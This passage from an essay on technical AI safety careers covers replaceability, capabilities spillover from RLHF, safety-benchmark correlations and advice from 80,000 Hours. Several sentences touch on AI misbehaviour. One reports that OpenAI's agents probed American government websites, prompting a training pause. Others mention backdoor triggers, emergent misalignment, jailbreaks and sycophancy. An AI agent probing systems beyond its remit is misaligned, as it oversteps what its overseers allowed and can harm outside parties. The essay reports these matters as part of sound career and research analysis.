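Neither programme reserves computing time for safety research, although Besiroglu and colleagues recommended in 2024 that public computing prioritise interpretability, safety and other work that companies are likely to neglect. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, reserves its cluster for safety researchers. By 2023 it was lending them time on 256 A100 chips, enough for 64 people to use four each at once. In July 2025 the UK AI Security Institute started the Alignment Project with £15 million for alignment research, including academic work. The project offered grants of up to £1 million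 and free cloud computing from Amazon. The original sum would have paid for 15 of the largest grants, enough to support some good groups but not a whole field.

A university can get more computing from a cash grant by buying its own machines. In 2024, a machine with eight A100s cost less than $200,000 to buy, while reserving a similar one from Amazon for five years cost about $650,000, according to Khandelwal and colleagues. The purchase price leaves out electricity and staff, so the true saving is smaller, but it is still a good reason to buy for a group that will use the hardware most of the time.

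### The merits of an academic post

The best argument for a university career is independence. A professor can publish a finding that embarrasses a company without asking its permission, and tenure protects her if the company objects. Besiroglu and colleagues give the example of a well-known paper criticizing large language models. According to press reports, Google dismissed one of its employees over her part in it, though Google said she had resigned.

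Academics are not fully independent, however. A researcher who fine-tunes a commercial model depends on the company's prices and rules, and the company can withdraw the model before anyone repeats the experiment. Open-weight models avoid this problem because nobody can take back a downloaded copy. Funding can also tie academics to companies. Hao and colleagues could identify the type of funder for roughly 1,000 foundation-model papers. About 29 per cent of these had some corporate funding, though about 85 per cent had government funding.

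Universities also allow a wider choice of research questions. Academic representatives told yams and colleagues in 2024 that they mainly wanted iterators, as other employers did, but they valued connectors more than the large companies or small safety organisations did. They particularly liked work relating current language models to older ideas about AI, and they treated today's dominant type of model as one approach among several. Someone with an unusual idea may therefore find academics more receptive. If the next dangerous systems closely resemble current ones, though, some of this more varied work will be irrelevant to them.

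A student can do safety research under a supervisor who does not call it that. 80,000 Hours notes that much relevant academic research goes by other names, such as interpretability, adversarial examples and backdoor learning, which studies hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. The imaginary project on planted faults could be a thesis in several computer-security groups. Professors also train students for years rather than months, so they have time to find out whether a student can work without close supervision.

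A professor gives up time and money for this freedom. 80,000 Hours guesses that academic safety posts pay less than those at companies and nonprofits. Professors also teach, sit on committees and apply for grants, which are getting harder to win. In the 2025 financial year the National Science Foundation made about 20 per cent fewer new awards, and the share of proposals it funded fell from 26 to 19 per cent, according to Allen and Taufer. At that rate an average applicant must write about five proposals to win one grant, up from about four. This work leaves less time for research and supervision, which are the main reasons to take the job.

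Students and professors can get around some of these limits by working with companies. Besiroglu and colleagues found that joint teams of academics and companies had built about a fifth of the largest models since 2012, and that such projects often served as a route into industry. A PhD student who interns with a company's safety team gets a few months with models and data that the university lacks, and has time during the rest of the degree to work on questions the company would not have chosen.

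The choice of department matters as much as the choice to do a PhD. Before accepting an offer, an applicant can ask current students how many chips each can use and for how long, whether one job can run across several machines, and whether the group pays for commercial models. The answers vary enormously. One respondent told Khandelwal and colleagues about a cluster that all Swiss universities would soon share, which they found would have 10,000 H100s. A professor at an American liberal arts college had four gaming chips in a desktop computer.

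## Whether someone else would have done the job

Advisers use "replaceability" to mean the extent to which someone else would have done much the same work. A professor who loses an applicant usually offers the place to the next person on the list, and a safety team at an AI company may do the same, so some of what a newcomer achieves in either post would have happened anyway. Replaceability matters to the choice between engineering and research because employers find engineers and scientists in different places, and some of those places have far more good substitutes than others.

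### How 80,000 Hours changed its view

80,000 Hours made replaceability one of its first big ideas and later tried to moderate it. *Just what is making a difference*, an early post, starts with a car crash. A survivor pushes the paramedics aside and gives her mother first aid. She saves her mother's life but permanently damages her mother's spine, whereas the paramedics would have helped her mother recover fully. The post argues that what counts is the difference between what happened and what would have happened otherwise. Careers that people think of as ethical attract many applicants, so the runner-up would do almost as well. 80,000 Hours concluded that the difference most people make by taking such a job is "almost zero". The post now carries a warning that it is out of date.

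80,000 Hours withdrew that conclusion in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), and apologised for oversimplifying it. The argument shows that a person's true effect is smaller than it looks, but not how much smaller, and half of a large effect is still large. There were three reasons to think the true effect was well above zero. The employer might not find anyone else at the same salary, the person offered the job may be much better than the employer's second choice, and the runner-up does something else useful instead. 80,000 Hours worried that its old message had discouraged people from joining valuable organisations, including its own.

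Benjamin Todd, then its chief executive, later explained how he would estimate the effect. Koehler, Todd and colleagues (2020), in *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs*, define a "replaceability factor" as a person's true effect divided by the effect they seem to have. A doctor who appears to save 100 lives but really adds 10 has a factor of 10 per cent, so a low factor means that a person is easy to replace. Todd listed four influences on it:

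- An extra worker usually does less good than the average one, because the existing doctors already treat the most urgent cases.
- One more willing worker pushes pay down slightly, so employers hire slightly more people.
- Some people achieve much more than their pay reflects.
- Displaced candidates do something else.

Todd guessed that the second influence alone would halve a person's effect on average. His interviewer, Arden Koehler, called this "suspiciously convenient". The true figure could lie anywhere between two extremes. In a profession with a fixed number of members, each entrant takes another's place. A fast-growing organisation may hire everyone above a certain standard, and then each recruit is a real addition until the organisation reaches full size, which can take years.

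He still advised people not to dwell on replaceability, because it is hard to work out and other uncertainties are much larger than a factor of two. A later 80,000 Hours article, *Counterfactuals and how they change our view of what does good*, recommends neglected problems and jobs that suit the person unusually well. Someone very well suited to a job probably outperforms whoever would have had it instead, so considering fit already accounts for part of replaceability.

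### A formula and an example

A simple formula combines the three reasons from 2015:

Effect = y − p × (n − d)

Here y is what a person would produce in the job, n is what the next candidate would produce in it, d is what that candidate would produce elsewhere if they didn't get it, and p is the chance that the employer would have filled the job anyway.

Suppose an engineer would produce 1.0 units of useful safety work a year, and the next candidate would produce 0.8 in the same job or 0.3 elsewhere. The probability p that someone else would have filled the post is 0.8. If someone else would have filled it, the engineer's effect is 1.0 − 0.8 + 0.3 = 0.5. If it would have stayed empty, the effect is the full 1.0. The average is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.6, so Todd's factor is 60 per cent.

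She also has to subtract the value of her own next-best option. If she could join another safety team where the same formula gives 0.5, taking this job adds only 0.1. If she would otherwise build shopping websites, it adds the full 0.6.

The displaced candidate's output, d, is the hardest input to estimate. That person may displace somebody in turn, so strictly d should be calculated by applying the formula again to their next job. Koehler raised the further problem that if the world has only a hundred good jobs in a field, whoever misses the last one has nowhere useful to go. With d at zero, the engineer's effect falls to 0.36. If a shortage of supervisors also fixes the number of places, so that somebody is certain to fill this one, the effect falls to 0.2, the difference between the two candidates. Todd accepted the point but noted that a displaced person can at least earn money elsewhere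 and donate some of it.

The value of d also depends on whose priorities count. An engineer who thinks interpretability is the urgent problem would see little value in freeing someone to work on safety research she considers a dead end.

### How far ahead the best candidate is

The gap between y and n depends on how much people differ. 80,000 Hours' *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds?* (2019) describes a spreadsheet that simulated random applicants under two assumptions. When ability followed a normal distribution, as height does, the best applicant's lead over the second shrank to about 0.3 standard deviations as more people applied, then stayed there. When output followed a log-normal distribution, as incomes and academic citations typically do, a few people were many times better than the rest. The gap then grew as more people applied, because a larger pool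 is more likely to include someone exceptional.

The formula depends on the ratio between the two candidates' output, so top candidates in competitive fields are easier to replace than this suggests. If output is the exponential of a bell-curve score with a standard deviation of 1, a lead of 0.3 standard deviations means that the runner-up produces exp(−0.3), or 74 per cent, as much as the winner. More applicants raise both people's output, so the absolute gap widens while the runner-up's share stays about the same. If the standard deviation is 0.4, the runner-up produces 89 per cent as much.

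When an employer hires ten people at once, the person who just missed out is nearly as good as the last one hired. In the log-normal version, the gap between the tenth and eleventh applicants was only a twentieth of the gap between the first and second. If the employer is sure to fill all ten places, the last recruit's effect is roughly d, the value of what the eleventh applicant does instead. The best of the ten has a much larger effect, but new recruits rarely know where they ranked.

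80,000 Hours was unsure which assumption is right. Some evidence suggests that output follows a bell curve even among doctors. People who would be terrible at a job or could get a better one seldom apply, so real applicants may be more alike than those in the model. Employers also misjudge candidates, and the gaps shrank when 80,000 Hours let the employer's estimate vary from about 0.4 to 2.2 times a candidate's true output. If an organisation could run the same hiring round five times and choose three or four different people, its first choice is unlikely to be much better than its second.

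In one survey, leaders in the effective altruism movement put the difference in value between their first and second choices for a job at a median of $50,000 for junior staff and $225,000 for senior staff. The averages were roughly twice as high, so some leaders gave much larger figures. These estimates may be too high, because employers tend to believe in the choices they have just made.

### Four jobs compared

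The inputs vary widely between jobs. The numbers in this table are invented. Each job's output is set to 1.0, so the last column gives the share of a person's output that would not have happened without them.

| Job | Next candidate's output (n) | Chance the post is filled anyway (p) | Displaced person's output elsewhere (d) | Share that is the person's own effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General engineering at an AI company | 0.9 | 100% | 0 | 0.10 |
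| Engineering on its safety team | 0.8 | 80% | 0.3 | 0.60 |
| Engineering at a small safety nonprofit | 0.6 | 50% | 0.4 | 0.90 |
| Academic or independent safety research | 0.2 | 100% | 0 | 0.80 |

AI companies can recruit general engineers from the whole software industry at very high pay. The next candidate is probably almost as good and would otherwise take another technology job, so displacing them does nothing for safety. Koehler suggested that the main thing to avoid is a job that somebody with no interest in doing good would do just as well. If the work is harmful because it speeds up AI, being replaceable also reduces the harm a person adds by taking the job. 80,000 Hours warns against relying on this, since a fraction of a large harm can still be large and most non-consequentialist moral theories forbid doing harm even when someone else would do it.

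The safety team's figures depend on whether the employer insists on people who care about safety. Todd explained in 2020 that DeepMind and OpenAI could not get more safety researchers simply by spending more. People who care a great deal about the outcome tend to choose better topics than people who only find the field interesting, and money can't quickly make anyone care. This makes a scientist harder to replace than an engineer, who often works on questions that others have chosen. Andy Jones's advertisement left it unclear whether Anthropic's engineers had to share its concerns. If they don't have to, the next candidate might yield 0.95 and the displaced one nothing, and the engineer's share falls from 0.60 to 0.24.

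A small nonprofit has fewer good applicants and needs people who can work almost unsupervised, so it is more likely to leave a post empty. The runner-up for a job there probably wants to work on safety and will look for another way to do it.

In academic or independent research, someone else will usually take the studentship or grant but probably study something different. The risk is that another researcher reaches the same result. In June 2025, for example, OpenAI's staff and an outside group separately reported similar internal causes of emergent misalignment. On a topic that crowded, n could be 0.9 and the share only 0.10. A researcher can reduce this risk by choosing a question that few others are working on, while an engineer mostly can't choose who else applies for the job.

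A job with a higher share is not necessarily better. With the shares in the table, an engineer who would produce 1.5 units on a company's safety team and 1.0 at a nonprofit would have the same effect in either job, 0.9 units. She might produce more at the company because she would have more computing power and more experienced colleagues.

### Applicants, places and vacancies

Many research fellowships in AI safety accept fewer than 3 per cent of applicants, according to one count that was still unpublished in spring 2026. People apply to several, so their overall chances are better. Someone with an independent 3 per cent chance at each of six fellowships would have about a 17 per cent chance of getting into at least one.

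Despite such competition, many of the same fellowships admit fewer people than they have room for, so an applicant who meets the standard and turns down an offer may leave an empty place. This is the hiring by threshold that Todd described, and it makes low acceptance rates poor evidence that an applicant is replaceable.

Jobs after the fellowships are harder to judge. Between 2,000 and 2,500 people should finish research fellowships in 2026. If 80 per cent of them went on to work in the field, as MATS reports for its fellows before 2025, they would need 1,600 to 2,000 jobs. That is several times the number of people in the technical field in 2022, which 80,000 Hours estimated at about 300. The field has grown quickly since then, and some people attend more than one fellowship. Even so, many of these fellows will probably have to work elsewhere, and for them d is close to zero.

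MATS's figure of 80 per cent is also a poor guide to what the programme changed, because the programme admits the strongest applicants instead of those it would help most. Ryan Kidd told Into AI Safety that his fellows are "overdetermined to be great researchers", and credited part of their success to references from well-known mentors. He said that after years of tracking results he still found it hard to tell what fellows would have done without the programme. If 60 of every 100 fellows would have found safety work anyway, the programme changed the careers of 20. About 10 per cent of those earlier fellows founded organisations, which may matter more, since founders create jobs. A tally of alumni from several programmes also came to around 80 per cent, but its compiler gave reasons to distrust it. A better test would compare people who narrowly got in with people who narrowly missed.

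Employers rarely publish how long a vacancy lasts, but some evidence suggests that jobs stay open for lack of suitable people. Koehler and colleagues discuss a 2018 recruiting round at Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, in which more than a hundred applicants had very strong CVs. The funder gave about a dozen people trials and hired five, although it had billions of dollars and could easily have paid for more. Todd concluded that many people had strong CVs but few could start useful research straight away. These were research jobs at a grantmaker, so the case is only indirect evidence about engineers.

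Anthropic advertised for a research engineer in alignment in April 2024 and was still advertising much the same job in July 2026. A single unfilled vacancy can't explain this, since the team was growing very fast over the same period. Anthropic seems to have been continuously hiring anyone who met its standard. If so, an engineer who meets the standard adds to the team instead of displacing someone, but the open post doesn't help an engineer who just misses it.

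### How the engineering route worked for those who tried it

Guides to the engineering route feature successes such as Daniel Ziegler and Catherine Olsson. Less is recorded about people who tried it without success. When Jones advertised for engineers in 2021, a self-taught web programmer replied that he had spent four years looking for a way into machine learning or AI safety and had found it frustrating. He complained that people were constantly told the problem was an emergency, yet only programmers in the top 1 per cent who could live near San Francisco seemed to be allowed to help.

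Redwood Research's machine learning boot camp, which ran at about that time, had 500 applicants for 20 places. Redwood expanded it to 30 places and still turned away 94 per cent of applicants, including many it described as promising and competent. Someone suggested that the rejected applicants teach themselves from the same curriculum, and one of them set up an online group to do so.

Kidd recalled that even in the summer of 2022, when funding for AI safety projects was easy to get, large numbers of people moved to the San Francisco Bay Area and very few found jobs. He thought they had come about two years too early. He still advises Americans who want a technical safety job to move there, because people share so much useful knowledge in person that never appears in print. He thinks someone who can't move can get a good part of the benefit from a three-month programme.

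These accounts don't show what share of people succeeded, because nobody knows how many retrained as engineers after reading the guides. The closest figure to a base rate is Todd's general estimate that a typical application succeeds 1 to 10 per cent of the time. At 2 per cent, a person needs about 35 applications for an even chance of one offer, and at 6 per cent about 12. A field can therefore be short of skilled people and still reject most of those who apply. Todd advised applying when in doubt, since a few months of applications can lead to a job lasting years, and keeping a much less competitive fallback.

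### Joining OpenAI after the 2024 departures

Jan Leike, who had advised students to take PhDs when he was at DeepMind, resigned from OpenAI in May 2024. He and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who left the same week, had led its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Leike said publicly that safety had come second to products, and OpenAI broke up the team. It also emerged that the company had pressed departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it. People who cared about safety then had to decide whether anyone like them should still take a job there.

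LessWrong users argued about this soon afterwards. One gave a 40 per cent chance that in four years it would seem clear that safety researchers should have stopped working at OpenAI altogether. He was more confident in a weaker rule, that nobody should join without a concrete plan for doing good there, and that even then they should doubt the plan. Another replied that the fewer safety-minded people want to work at OpenAI, the stronger the case for any one of them to do so, and that after so many public scandals new recruits would at least know what they were getting into. The counterargument was that junior staff have almost no power to change the company and could be useful elsewhere, and that their presence would let OpenAI claim to take safety seriously, as it had done by pointing to the Superalignment team.

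The formula gives some support to the case for joining, but less than it first appears to. Suppose that, because of the boycott, the job would otherwise go to someone who cares less, and the next candidate's output falls from 0.8 to 0.4. That person would not have worked on safety elsewhere, so d also falls, from 0.3 to zero. The recruit's share then rises only from 0.60 to 0.68. It rises to 0.80 if OpenAI would also have left half of such posts empty.

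Scarcity also strengthens the objection that safety researchers give a company cover by improving its reputation. Each recruit adds more to that reputation when hardly anyone is willing to join than when dozens are queuing. Anyone who justifies taking the job by being hard to replace therefore has to count this harm in full as well.

The disagreement is mostly about y, what a recruit can achieve at OpenAI at all. The sceptics have the better evidence on whether a recruit can change the company, since Leike ran one of its main safety teams and still left in frustration. But an engineer who joins a team with access to internal models can produce useful results without changing how the company is run. OpenAI's 2025 study of emergent misalignment, for example, relied on a version of GPT-4o that outsiders could not get.

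The choice then depends on the engineer's alternatives. If she has an offer from Anthropic or Google DeepMind, she gives up little by avoiding OpenAI and gains a good deal if the sceptics are right. If only OpenAI's safety team makes her an offer, she may lose several years of safety work by refusing it, so the case for joining is much stronger.

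## Whether safety engineering speeds up AI development

An engineer on OpenAI's safety team may produce results that nobody else would have and still help the company build more powerful AI. Capabilities spillover is the degree to which safety work makes AI systems more powerful or makes them arrive sooner. Some people in the field think this spillover is reason enough to refuse any job at a leading AI company, and one of them has made this argument to software engineers in particular.

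### Why engineers are more exposed than scientists

In the imaginary project on planted faults, the scientist mainly produces a conclusion about safety training, which is hard to sell. The engineer produces a faster way of generating text, a script that trains models on many chips, and a set of graders. Colleagues who make the company's chatbot more capable need the same things. The engineer also has less control over how the work is used, because engineers usually have less say over research goals and the company keeps the code when they leave.

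Daniel Ziegler, for example, joined OpenAI to work on safety, and two years later he was helping to build GPT-3, which was not a safety project.

*Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further, arguing that no company has a workable plan for controlling AI that is smarter than people and that one more researcher is unlikely to change that. An engineer who does find something important may have signed an agreement not to take it elsewhere. The post adds that the companies spend most of their resources on making models more capable, and that nobody knows at what point this becomes catastrophic. These are mainly arguments against the companies, and an engineer could accept all of them and still think that a particular safety job does more good than harm.

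### The reply

Defenders of safety jobs at frontier AI companies argue first that safety research needs the best models. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) lists stronger models, more computing power, better infrastructure and stronger collaborators among the advantages of working inside one. OpenAI's study of emergent misalignment is a good example of research that benefits from this access.

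They also say that the companies would have developed the useful techniques anyway, so the safety team's work brings powerful AI forward only a little. They add that employees who worry about the risks influence what a company does. The claim about influence is the weakest for engineers. 80,000 Hours says that changing a company's culture probably shouldn't be a big reason to join one. One of the eleven experts whose opinions it collected in *Anonymous advice* would recommend taking a job that advances AI in order to lobby from inside, but only to someone very senior.

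### The dispute over RLHF

RLHF is the best test of these claims because it began as safety research and was later used in ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Paul Christiano, who led much of the early work on RLHF, defended that work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023).

Before 2017, he wrote, most researchers he spoke to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements, so few of them were interested in the deeper problems with the idea, such as a model that does things its human judges can't evaluate. He wanted a working version so that people would move on to those problems. His team refined the method until it seemed ready for use in products, and some members began applying it. That effort later became a separate team.

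Christiano thought the speed-up was small, both because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well as RLHF and because safety researchers were a small part of the field. His "wild guess" was that his work on RLHF and early language models put him among the 100 people who had most accelerated AI, but not among the top ten. He estimated that he contributed a few tenths of a per cent of progress between 2017 and 2020, which he thought might have brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

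A commenter disagreed strongly. He thought RLHF was almost the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft that led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. By one estimate, ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users two months after its launch. He also doubted that others would soon have done the same, because the only other company with its own RLHF system was Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded.

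Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded because it was easy to use and conversational, and because the public had not noticed how good language models had become. He pointed to two earlier OpenAI models, one trained on examples and the other with RLHF, and called the difference between them modest. Other readers warned that the models' training data might also have differed. The critic offered Sydney, Microsoft's erratic Bing chatbot, as an example of what happens without RLHF. But he was relying on another user's guess about how Microsoft had trained it, and others thought Microsoft had just trained it badly. Neither comparison isolates the effect of RLHF well enough to show how much it mattered.

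The two disagreed less once they gave numbers. The critic put total investment in AI at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, so his $10 billion was an increase of 2 to 5 per cent, which Christiano could accept. Christiano estimated that ChatGPT's release had brought powerful AI forward by one to four weeks. The critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks, partly because he thought the $10 billion went more directly towards general AI than most investment does. He credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's effect.

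Another commenter argued that Christiano's work on RLHF had achieved nothing if someone else would have invented it anyway, and had done harm if not. Christiano answered that most science mainly makes things happen sooner, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. He is right, but his answer also limits the benefit he can claim. If others would have developed RLHF two years later, both the harm from having it early and the head start for safety research last only two years.

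Christiano admitted that this head start was worth less than he had hoped. He had expected follow-up methods such as AI debate to start working on fairly small models, and was wrong by a factor of about a hundred. He also thought the argument that safety researchers had done harm was stronger for their help in training large language models than for RLHF. This is the part of the exchange that matters most to engineers, because training large models depends heavily on engineering.

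### How many weeks a project can cost

Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 people work on AI safety. They do about 19 researcher-years of work (1,000/52) in each week before powerful AI arrives. A project that adds 100 researcher-years of progress would therefore make up for bringing powerful AI forward by about five weeks (100/19). At the same rate, ChatGPT's release took between 19 and 77 researcher-years from safety work by Christiano's estimate, and between 154 and 308 by his critic's.

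An engineer who adds one researcher-year of safety progress a year breaks even if their work also brings powerful AI forward by a thousandth of a year, or just under nine hours, for every year worked. One of the anonymous experts suggested estimating the actual effect from attendance at the NeurIPS conference. About 6,000 authors attended in 2021, so one more person increases the research effort by 1/6,000. Another expert thought that top researchers and engineers single-handedly account for a large part of progress, which would mean that far fewer people determine how fast AI advances.

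The table shows how many researcher-years safety loses for each year an engineer works, assuming that progress is proportional to the number of people who set the pace. The columns show how much of the engineer's work helps to advance AI.

| People who set the pace of AI progress | 10% of the work (a typical safety project) | 50% (shared training infrastructure) | 100% (a capabilities job) |
|---|---|---|---|
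| 6,000 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 200 | 0.50 | 2.50 | 5.00 |

An engineer who adds one researcher-year does more good than harm wherever the table's figure is below 1. This is true in every row for safety projects with little spillover, but not for shared infrastructure if only 200 people set the pace of AI development. The table probably overstates the losses, because progress also depends on chips, which an extra engineer doesn't supply.

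The example ignores when the weeks lost to a project occur, which could change the answer. They are the last weeks before powerful AI arrives, when the field may be much larger. If it has 10,000 people by then, the same project breaks even at less than four days. Those people will also be working with models much more like the dangerous ones, so a week of their work may be worth more than an average week now.

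Some problems also take a fixed number of years however many people work on them. One anonymous expert imagined a problem that takes 20 years to solve before human-level AI exists and 10 years afterwards, when humanity has only 5 years to solve it. Researchers could do half the work in those 5 years, so they would need to have spent 10 years on the other half beforehand. For each year sooner that human-level AI arrived, they would complete a twentieth less of the solution, and a larger field couldn't make up the difference.

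However, slowing AI now may make it advance faster later, because chips keep improving and a company that starts late can scale up its models very quickly. Christiano preferred a world in which training the first transformative AI costs $10 billion to one in which it costs $1 billion, because fast growth from a low base leaves less time to study nearly dangerous models. If he is right, some of the lost weeks would be regained when they are most useful. The example also leaves out the good that earlier AI might do and the time that governments need to prepare.

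### Which safety scores rise with general ability

An engineer can't estimate how a project will affect when advanced AI arrives, but can check whether it improves safety in particular or only makes models better at everything. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to do this for the benchmarks used to measure progress in AI safety. Their paper, *Safetywashing*, is named after their term for presenting improvements in general ability as progress on safety.

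The researchers scored 26 chat models on twelve tests of general ability, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They combined the results into one capabilities score using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test results that varies most between models. That score accounted for 71 per cent of the variation. They then ranked the models by capabilities and by each safety benchmark, and measured how closely each safety ranking matched the capabilities ranking.

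The measure of agreement, Spearman's correlation, is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. For n models it is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n × (n² − 1))

If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capabilities and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety, the squared differences in rank add up to 4, so the correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. Ren and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.68 between pairs of capabilities tests, and called anything below 0.4 low. The table gives some of their results, with every benchmark scored so that higher means safer.

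| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising stronger models | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Human jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests under attack | −0.31 |
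| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Scores on around half of the benchmarks studied rose with models' general ability, so a developer could improve them by training a larger model. More capable models did worse on the last two benchmarks in the table.

A safety measure can correlate with capability because of how it is calculated. The Brier score, a common measure of whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy across the chat models. Suppose one model is 90 per cent sure of its answers and gets 90 per cent of them right, while another is 60 per cent sure and gets 60 per cent right. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the formula gives the first an error of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and the second 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so the more accurate model looks better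 calibrated. A measure that leaves out this term had a correlation with accuracy of only 0.20. An engineer who chooses the metric for a safety experiment therefore helps determine whether the team can mistake a better model for a safer one.

The results are narrower than the paper's title suggests. They show that more capable models score higher on some safety tests. They don't show that safety research makes models more capable, which is the question that concerns spillover. The sample also included models with as few as half a billion parameters, and such a wide range of ability tends to strengthen correlations. QuALITY's high correlation is unsurprising because it is a reading test, which researchers on supervision use as material for experiments. Ren and colleagues also left out research on models' internal workings and on hidden triggers because neither had well-established benchmarks,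 so the imaginary project on planted faults would fall outside the study.

Later studies mostly support the warning about benchmarks. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. Safety benchmarks meant to measure the same thing often ranked the models quite differently. Accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, agreed better with tests of reasoning than with other tests of bias, although it is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model.

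*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) gives a reason to be cautious about small samples. It reports that the correlation between two benchmarks for AI agents was −0.64 among seven models but 0.02 among 18. Ren and colleagues' 26 models are a better sample, but moderate correlations such as the −0.31 for jailbreaks could still change with a different set of models.

The finding that some risks grow with ability may be the most useful one for choosing a project. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) notes preliminary reports from several benchmarks that more capable agents are easier to attack or misbehave more on their own, though the review did not check these reports. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that GPT-5 might count as less safe than GPT-2 simply because GPT-2 could not help anyone design a weapon. Larger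 models won't fix such problems, so an engineer who works on them is less likely to duplicate progress that a company's other teams would have made anyway.

### Advice on avoiding spillover

Dan Hendrycks, who contributed the idea for the Safetywashing study, had earlier written advice for researchers with Thomas Woodside. They advised measuring general ability alongside safety in every project and counting as progress only safety gains beyond those that come with general ability. Their example is anomaly detection, the ability to notice inputs unlike those a model trained on. Image classifiers that are more accurate on ordinary pictures also tend to detect anomalies better. But if that trend held, even a perfect classifier would score only about 88 on anomaly detection, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. To do better, researchers have to improve anomaly detection at any given level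 of classification accuracy.

They also advised splitting vague goals into parts. Truthfulness, for example, combines accuracy, calibration and honesty, and they regarded only calibration and honesty as safety goals. They recommended work on attacks that fool models, which seldom improves general accuracy, and warned against training models on people's preferences about ordinary tasks, because people prefer smarter models. They saw no need to spend years working on general capabilities before starting on safety.

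This last warning is aimed at the work that Christiano defends. He compared avoiding it to opposing a better tax code so that people will resent taxes more. He also thought that a field that refused every problem useful to companies might end up doing no engineering, and would then be unable to put its ideas into practice. Hendrycks and Woodside don't ask researchers to refuse every such problem. They accept that safety work can make a product more useful and that researchers may one day have to accept some spillover in exchange for safety. Their test is easy to apply to a safety method that changes a model but much harder to apply to infrastructure, because a faster training system has no safety score of its own and its effect depends on who else in the company uses it.

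### What 80,000 Hours advises

80,000 Hours calls working at a leading AI company "complicated". It wrote in its 2023 summary that many roles had high potential for impact, but in the current version it says that some do. Arden Koehler (2024), introducing the revision on the Effective Altruism Forum, wrote that events over the previous year had made the organisation more concerned.

It recommends safety research and engineering, information security and some policy jobs. It advises against most other roles, including engineering that makes models more powerful, unless the applicant has great confidence in the company's leadership. Its rule of thumb is to avoid work that mainly speeds up progress towards transformative AI. It treats RLHF as a hard case because it helped people control models but has arguably sped up the field.

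80,000 Hours thinks that training larger models on more data speeds up AI the most, and that fine-tuning existing models and building applications with them speeds it up less. Similarly, one of the anonymous experts was most worried about published work that makes training large models more efficient, such as better optimisers and hardware, and less worried about alignment work that makes a model more useful without improving its understanding of the world. By this standard, an engineer on a safety team who improves the company's distributed training system may speed up AI more than a colleague on another team who builds a customer-service product.

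The other experts disagreed. Two thought that advancing AI was acceptable only in private, if at all. Another thought people worried too much about this, because one engineer's effect is usually small and the skills and influence gained can easily outweigh it. A fourth thought early-career people should usually accept technical jobs at these companies, because they learn more than enough to make up for the harm a junior employee can do. 80,000 Hours asked 22 people, chosen for their range of views, and only half replied, so the number on each side means little.

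Several experts were more concerned about how the job could affect the engineer. One would not be surprised to hear of someone who joined OpenAI or DeepMind to learn, made friends there, and came to think the risks were overblown without ever hearing a good argument for that view. 80,000 Hours advises employees to keep friends who share their concerns, save enough money to leave, and notice if their work changes. It has also heard of companies encouraging applicants for safety jobs to try other roles instead. Before accepting an offer, an engineer can ask whether this happens and which other teams use the safety team's code.

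Some critics think the advice is too favourable to AI companies. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* objects that the 80,000 Hours job board lists non-safety jobs at these companies, including engineering support. *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context* includes a comment that the guidance gave the most ethically motivated people permission to join companies when they might have accepted academic salaries, and so weakened universities as independent critics. 80,000 Hours recommends an article by Holden Karnofsky on what AI companies can do to reduce risk, and discloses that he co-founded its largest funder and is married to Anthropic's president, who owns shares in Anthropic and OpenAI.

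In September 2026, according to the Associated Press, OpenAI paused training of its latest models after its agents had probed American government websites. It said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. Whoever builds those safeguards helps to end the pause, a kind of spillover that this advice barely covers. Hendrycks and Woodside had recognised that companies are more likely to release systems that seem safe, but considered the effect very small compared with working on capabilities directly. The effect is much larger while a company is waiting for its safety engineers. An engineer who wants the pause to last could refuse the work, but then OpenAI might resume with weaker safeguards, and its competitors would not have stopped. Taking the job makes more sense for someone who believes that the company will wait until the safeguards work.

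## What AI coding agents do to the demand for engineers

Coding agents are AI systems that write, run and correct code over many steps with limited supervision. The engineers who build safeguards for OpenAI's agents will probably use them to write much of their code. In 2021, when Andy Jones advertised for great engineers, Anthropic's staff still wrote their own code, and the company was short of people who could do that well. If agents now write most of the code, that shortage may be ending, and someone who spends three years learning to program may be too late to help.

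### What the companies report

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's codebase, up from the low single digits before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026 the typical Anthropic engineer added eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

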